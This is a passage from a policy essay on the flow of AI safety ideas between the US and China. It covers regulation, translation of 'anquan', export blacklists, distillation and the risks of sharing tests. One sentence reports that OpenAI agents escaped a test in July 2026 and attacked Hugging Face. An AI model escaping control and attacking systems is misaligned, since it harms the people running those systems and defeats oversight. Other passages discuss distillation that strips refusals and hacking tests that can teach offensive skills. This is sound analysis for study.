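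China's final rules ban AI partners for minors, where the draft had required a guardian's consent. Americans had proposed similar bans first. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, but the governor vetoed it. A US Senate bill that October would have banned AI companions for minors nationwide. The CAC may have known about these proposals, or it may have listened to Chinese parents during the comment period. Distressing stories about children and chatbots were circulating in both countries, so each could have arrived at similar rules independently. If the idea did spread from one country to the other, it more likely went from the United States to China.

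That could change, because state legislators who want to borrow from the Chinese companion rules can now work from Singer and Sheehan's English explanation, written for Carnegie's American readers.

### China as a reason not to regulate

Trump was due to sign the first version of the order on May 21. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, and he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead." *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep 'lead' over China* (Dang and Quaggin) also quotes him as saying that the order "could have been a blocker."

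The argument had come partly from David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, who telephoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. After the cancellation he made much the same case on television, saying in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* that the United States could lose the race if it created an "FDA for AI", and that the gap was only six to nine months.

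China may not have been Trump's real reason. One person told reporters that the president "just hates regulation," and several technology executives had lobbied against the draft overnight. Still, twelve days later Trump signed a version whose main known difference from the draft was a review period two-thirds shorter. If he meant what he said about the U.S. lead over China, fear of Chinese competition has affected American AI safety policy more than any Chinese rule has.

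Shipan and Volden would call this competition, like a town's fear of losing diners to a neighbor that allows smoking. This case is odd because China, the competitor, already has the stricter rules.

The day after the order was signed, Sheehan (2026) replied in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that China had had the most extensive and burdensome AI regulations in the world for four years, and had largely caught up during that time. The rules caused delays at first. Some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. When the 2023 measures took effect, the best Chinese models were far behind and seemed likely to fall further back. Less than two years later, DeepSeek's V3 model shook confidence in Silicon Valley and helped take hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American technology stocks.

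Sheehan claims only that a country can regulate AI and compete at the same time. He says regulation didn't cause the catch-up, and credits researchers, money and computing power, which he thinks matter far more than policy. The same factors explain why American companies, which have more money and chips, had regained some of their advantage by 2026.

That is enough to rebut the claim that all regulation means losing to China. Regulation may still have slowed Chinese companies, since nobody knows how fast they would have moved without it. The United States is also in a different position. A ChinaFile contributor argues that Chinese laboratories still rely on American ones to define the frontier, and to some extent train on the output of American models. A country that follows can make up for time lost to paperwork by learning from the leader, which the leader cannot do.

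China's rules are also a poor guide to the cost of testing for catastrophic risks, because they regulate what chatbots say much more strictly than what frontier models can do. In an interview that ChinAI recommended to its readers, Zhang Linghan, who helped draft TC260's chatbot standard, said that China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models and relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems promptly to the government. By this account, China had required rather little to address the dangers behind Trump's order, although both opponents and supporters of regulation in Washington tend to describe China as a heavy regulator of AI.

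### Can the tools be separated from the censorship?

Sheehan wants Americans to learn from how China makes its rules, though he warns against simply imitating Beijing. Chinese officials describe their method as "small, fast, flexible." They issue a narrow rule on one problem, reuse its tools in the next rule, and leave the details to technical standards that companies help write. Regulators learn how the technology works in the process. Sheehan thinks Washington could get similar experience through CAISI, whose staff already test models with American companies.

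Some Americans think even this is dangerous. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, a commentary from the free-market James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) describes how Chinese officials turned a light registration requirement into a license that depends partly on a model's agreement with "core socialist values." Loesel expects U.S. requirements to expand in the same way. One administration might ask a company to show that its model won't help build a cyberweapon, and a later one might ask it to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X."

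Loesel published this on May 7 and recommended voluntary testing through CAISI instead. The order's ban on licensing, which was already in the May draft, could therefore be what Dolowitz and Marsh call a negative lesson, one drawn from another country's mistake. But there is no evidence that its drafters had China in mind, and Americans have plenty of domestic reasons to dislike licensing.

The reply to Loesel is that a government can use a tool without sharing the purpose it was built for. A ChinaFile contributor makes the general case that China may show other governments "which levers work and which don't" even when their goals differ. The argument is most convincing for labels, because marking a picture as software-made does not require anyone to judge its content. California requires labels and has no censorship system. Narrow rules that build on one another could also serve almost any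 goal, since they are just a way of organizing the work.

Registration is separable too, as long as companies only have to notify the state. New York's registration of large AI developers gives the state a list of companies to supervise but no power to approve their models. Loesel's argument is stronger when a company has to wait for an official's answer. Even if officials asked about hacking instead of subversion, they could still attach other conditions in private. The Center for American Progress similarly warns that the Trump administration, which has issued an order against "woke AI," could secretly demand changes to what models say.

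Both Carvao and the Center want Congress to write limits into law. Carvao's include a narrow definition of the models that need testing, deadlines for reviews and a right of appeal, and the Center's include review by the courts. China's system offers little to copy on independent appeals, but it is more open than the American one about what companies have to do. TC260 published its chatbot test, including the pass marks, so any company can read it. The NSA has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, because they could help attackers, but the administration could still publish the rules on which companies should submit a model, how long a review may last and who decides.

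## What stops ideas from crossing, or changes them on the way?

Several things keep AI safety ideas from moving between the United States and China, including the NSA's secrecy about its hacking tests. Others get through but change on the way, often because of how someone translated a single word.

### One word for safety and security

TC260 has translated *anquan* (安全) as both "safety" and "security." The official English text of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* has "safety" in the title, but the first principle is a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security." The next year, China's chatbot standard used "security" in its own English title, "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service." CSET translated the same title with "safety" because the standard mainly covers preventing accidents and unforeseen problems rather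 than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

Neither English word conveys the political content to an American reader. China Media Project describes sample test questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped write. They test whether a model answers that advocating human rights can threaten state power, and that Taiwan's democratization undermines national unity. In July 2025 China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programs. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and described the government's efforts to preserve traditional culture. By the sample questions' criteria, those answers were safer than the one from Alibaba's model, which named some programs but also promoted government-sponsored ones.

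This ambiguity affects how Americans read Chinese promises. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers in the AIIA's December 2024 safety commitments. China Media Project objected that ten of the 17 signatories had also contributed to the chatbot standard. Their contributions show that these companies work with both meanings of *anquan*, but not that the pledge was about censorship. A company that promises to attack its own model before release may be testing whether it will produce a weapons recipe, a remark about Taiwan, or both.

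*Anquan* can also mean protection from foreign technology. CSET points out that the 2024 version of the chatbot requirements added an assessment of the supply chain for a model's hardware. An American safety tester would not normally look into where the chips came from, but a Chinese company that may lose access to American chips has good reason to check.

"Controllable" (可控) has changed meaning in China. When Chinese leaders called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, they mostly meant that China should control it. In 2025 the law professor Hong Yanqing used the same three words about TC260's second framework, but said they meant guarding against runaway AI that could threaten human survival, according to China Daily. An old slogan can make a foreign idea easier to accept, because an official who repeats it is saying nothing new, but it also makes it harder to tell what the official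 means.

### What Chinese translators leave out

Some changes are deliberate. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 Chinese sources on four Western essays about very advanced AI. One of the essays, "The Adolescence of Technology" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, probably reached more than a million Chinese readers. About 85 percent of the sources took no position on the essay they described, and most summarized its warnings seriously.

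The sources were much less faithful to what the essays said about China. Competition with the United States was a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it. A financial news service translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities."

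The study's author thinks contributors and editors probably censored themselves, since the originals are freely available in China and a few sources discussed the omitted passages openly. Readers of the edited versions learn why Amodei thinks AI is dangerous but not why he thinks China must not lead in it. The cuts probably help his warning spread, but they also hide a policy argument that Chinese officials will hear as soon as they talk to Americans.

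### Blacklists, visas and chips

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and several of its affiliates to its Entity List (Federal Register, 2025). Exporters need a license to send listed organizations American goods, software or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it listed Zhipu for advancing China's military modernization through AI research (*Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security*, 2025). In March the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

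The Beijing academy and Zhipu had both been unusually open to foreign work on safety. According to Sheehan, the academy hosted a full day of discussion on frontier AI safety between Chinese and Western scientists in June 2023. Zhipu's chief executive signed the international scientists' red lines in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments.

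MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would harm cooperation. In a statement published by Geopolitechs, Zhipu said that the decision had no factual basis and that it would stay active in global AI work, which it largely has. China Media Project reported six months later that Zhipu regularly sent people to international safety meetings, and CAISI tested its models in 2026. That July, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Asia Society, the defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after an American model refused to help. The listing restricts what Americans may send to Zhipu but doesn't stop them from using its models.

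The listing may have done more harm to private conversations, though nobody seems to have measured how many it prevented. An American who wants to explain an unpublished safety test to someone at Zhipu faces the same legal uncertainty that once kept some engineers out of standards meetings with Huawei.

Travel has become harder too. A 2020 American proclamation barred entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organizations that support China's military. When the two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research. Early in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have been held twice in China, twice in England and once in Italy, but never in the United States. These restrictions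 may be the reason, or the organizers may have preferred other places. Contact has continued, however. In April 2026 Xue Lan and Zeng Yi took part in a panel on existential risk hosted by US Senator Bernie Sanders.

Export controls also apply to some AI models. In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander reported that the US government was still limiting Anthropic's most capable Mythos model to approved American users. Chinese testers could therefore examine the public Claude models but not the kind of model that had revived the official talks. News reports that month said China was considering similar limits on foreign access to its best models, although Chinese laboratory leaders told Asia Society's visitors that they had felt no pressure to close their models. If Chinese laboratories stopped releasing open weights, CAISI could no longer test the newest Chinese models without their developers'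 help.

Several people in China's AI industry told Asia Society that American chip limits make models less safe, because companies short of computing power use less of it for testing. They have a reason to say this, since they want the chips, but the claim is plausible because a thorough safety test takes computing time that a company could use to train models or serve customers. Asia Society also found that most Chinese laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance, so they might not use extra chips for it.

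Chip limits could also give testers more time by slowing model releases. In November, after a further round of American restrictions, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, and that this interval was expected to reach a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing.

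### Each side's suspicions

Many Chinese experts suspect that Americans use safety as an excuse to hold China back. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects to "unilaterally defined" red lines and to the use of security as a bargaining chip. Cai Cuihong, the deputy director of the Fudan center that published the article, has said China would not be drawn into risk assessment or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US."

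In her remark, Cai objects to one country writing the rules for both. *AI Safety in China* shows that she made the remark while proposing that the two countries exchange methods for testing models and reporting incidents. Out of context, it sounds like a refusal to cooperate.

The same worry has affected the planned channel for AI incidents. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, argues that if one government alone defines a reportable incident, it can use the channel to pressure the other at any time, and that this is why Beijing insists on reciprocity.

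American safety campaigners have given their Chinese critics some grounds for suspicion. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a safety slowdown. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that he also wrote that the United States and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead. A Chinese reader can easily conclude that the slowdown is meant for China. Chinese policy advisers also have a standard party phrase, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." On that view, falling behind the United States is itself a security risk, and a foreign proposal to slow down makes it worse.

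Americans fear that China will offer safety promises in exchange for chips. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says the Chinese delegates in Geneva in 2024 wanted relief from export controls, and argues that Washington should reject any such deal. Asia Society's visitors to Shanghai in July 2026 were most often asked to get Chinese companies taken off American blacklists, and several people told them that if the United States really cared about safety, it would allow China more computing power. Neither account describes a formal offer.

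One of the visitors, Alvin Wang Graylin, favors a small trial in which Washington would conditionally remove a few companies that do no sensitive work, and could put them back if China did not keep its side of the bargain. The objection to a larger trade is that chips are useful as soon as they arrive, while a promise to test models carefully is hard to check. Sheehan adds that safety work done only to please another country will be half-hearted and won't succeed.

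The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip export controls were not on the agenda for the September negotiations, according to Huxiu. Leaving them out allowed the AI talks to go ahead, but kept the talks from addressing the subject that matters most to the Chinese side.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced the technique in 2015, and companies commonly use it on their own models. The dispute is over using it on a competitor's model without permission.

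In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. On September 8 three American security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu, of similar campaigns. In an advisory quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies said these campaigns formed "the core" of the companies' AI strategy. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about them.

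China's commerce ministry called U.S. accusations against Chinese AI firms groundless and threatened countermeasures. It accused the United States of seeking a "computing power monopoly," according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry had responded similarly in July to claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

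The Fudan article also accuses the United States of a double standard. Its best examples are Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained on output from OpenAI's models. Its other main example is weaker. The American company Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot had released that model for others to build on, so this was quite different from using fraudulent accounts.

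The accusations did not stop the official talks, which went ahead twelve days after the advisory. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October Washington had added no company to the Entity List for distillation.

The dispute has affected companies more. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to advance safety research and share good practice. By April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also using it to share information about Chinese distillation, which makes it an unlikely place for Chinese developers to learn about safety. In October Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history, to make its models' reasoning harder to copy. Safety researchers sometimes edit conversations to see how a model reacts, so the change may also hinder some of their work.

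Distillation may also spread a model's abilities without its safeguards, because a developer can collect only the useful answers and leave out the refusals. An April White House memo by Michael Kratsios warned of lost guardrails, but the ones it mentioned keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking," according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Those guardrails concern the political content of answers, which is closer to the CAC's idea of safety than to concerns about biological risk.

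The dispute over distillation is also hard to separate from the dispute over chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) explains that distillation could weaken American chip controls because it lets Chinese developers build on their rivals' abilities.

### When a test teaches the skill

A test for a dangerous ability can help someone build that ability. A hacking test, for instance, usually consists of tasks and a program that checks whether the model has solved them. A developer can use a common training method, having a model attempt the tasks thousands of times and rewarding each success. Even without the checking program, the tasks show which skills an attacker needs.

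Singer would let the two governments discuss how to organize red-teaming, but not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from a model or the specialist knowledge that developers give models in fields such as biology. He wants American officials to prepare with the leading developers, who know what would give away a trade secret. Sheehan would judge each technique by whether it adds much more to safety than to capability. Singer's rule is easier to follow in a meeting because it sorts information by type, while Sheehan's requires predicting how the other side will use each technique.

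Sheehan notes that during the Cold War the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. This technology made warheads safer without making them more destructive. In 2024 he thought AI safety had nothing comparable. The safety benefits of most testing methods still can't be separated as clearly from gains in capability.

Governments may keep tests secret because they fear leaks or because a test loses its value once developers have trained on it. The second reason applies even among allies. The Trump administration classified the hacking tests in its review program, and CAISI kept one of its programming tests private. Chinese testers can read CAISI's results but can't run that test or check it for mistakes.

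In Shanghai, Graylin heard a proposal for the United States and China to agree on a list of incident types, a reporting format and thresholds for action, following the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. This would avoid much of the problem, because an engineer could learn very little about building a dangerous model from a reporting form.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its members reportedly include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Asia Society describes it as mainly an effort to provide developing countries with infrastructure and training. At the opening of the World AI Conference the next day, Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years.

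Sandia National Laboratories noted in April 2025 that the Trump administration seemed to prefer moving away from multilateral AI governance, and that the United States and China disagreed about the role of the United Nations. According to Huxiu, the United States leads a separate supply-chain group, Pax Silica, with 24 member economies, and American officials are pressing other countries to choose between the two groups.

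WAICO may be an attempt to set standards before the United Nations can, or it may complement the UN's plans for training and affordable computing. Graylin thinks China intends to set standards first, but he expects WAICO to complement the UN's work in practice. He recommends that outsiders seek observer status and help with WAICO's technical work on testing.

If Americans stay away, they will have little influence on any safety rules that WAICO writes, and will hear about them late. An idea could still reach Americans through a member such as Brazil, or through the UN, which held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that same month. WAICO is too new for anyone to have traced a safety idea through it.

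### Does rivalry end borrowing or speed it up?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that talk of a race has distorted the debate over AI governance in both countries and undermined cooperation. The opposite argument is that rivals study each other closely and so pick up each other's ideas faster than they otherwise would.

American restrictions on China have not stopped all safety ideas from crossing. In 2024, TC260 took wording from President Biden's executive order, almost two years after the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips. Zhipu delayed a model for safety testing after the United States added the company to its Entity List. Moonshot cut hacking material from a model's training data about six weeks after the distillation advisory named the company, and may have done so partly out of fear of American sanctions.

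It is harder to show that rivalry speeds up borrowing. AI Frontiers found six Chinese articles on one of the four essays it tracked, 13 on another, and more than 20 each on "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay. It sees Chinese interest growing over time, while relations between the two countries worsened. But AI was also becoming more important, and the success of DeepSeek's models in early 2025 gave Chinese readers another reason to care about the subject. In the United States, close study of China has led to no known borrowing of a safety rule, and fear of Chinese competition has mostly been an argument against regulation.

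Rivalry hinders the exchange of practical knowledge more than the spread of published ideas. Zhipu could use ExploitBench because Carnegie Mellon researchers had made it public. But running such a test well takes skill, because a tester who cannot get a model to do its best will underestimate the danger. Much of that skill has not been written down, so Zhipu's engineers would have to learn it from American testers, who may not be sure they are allowed to talk to Zhipu.
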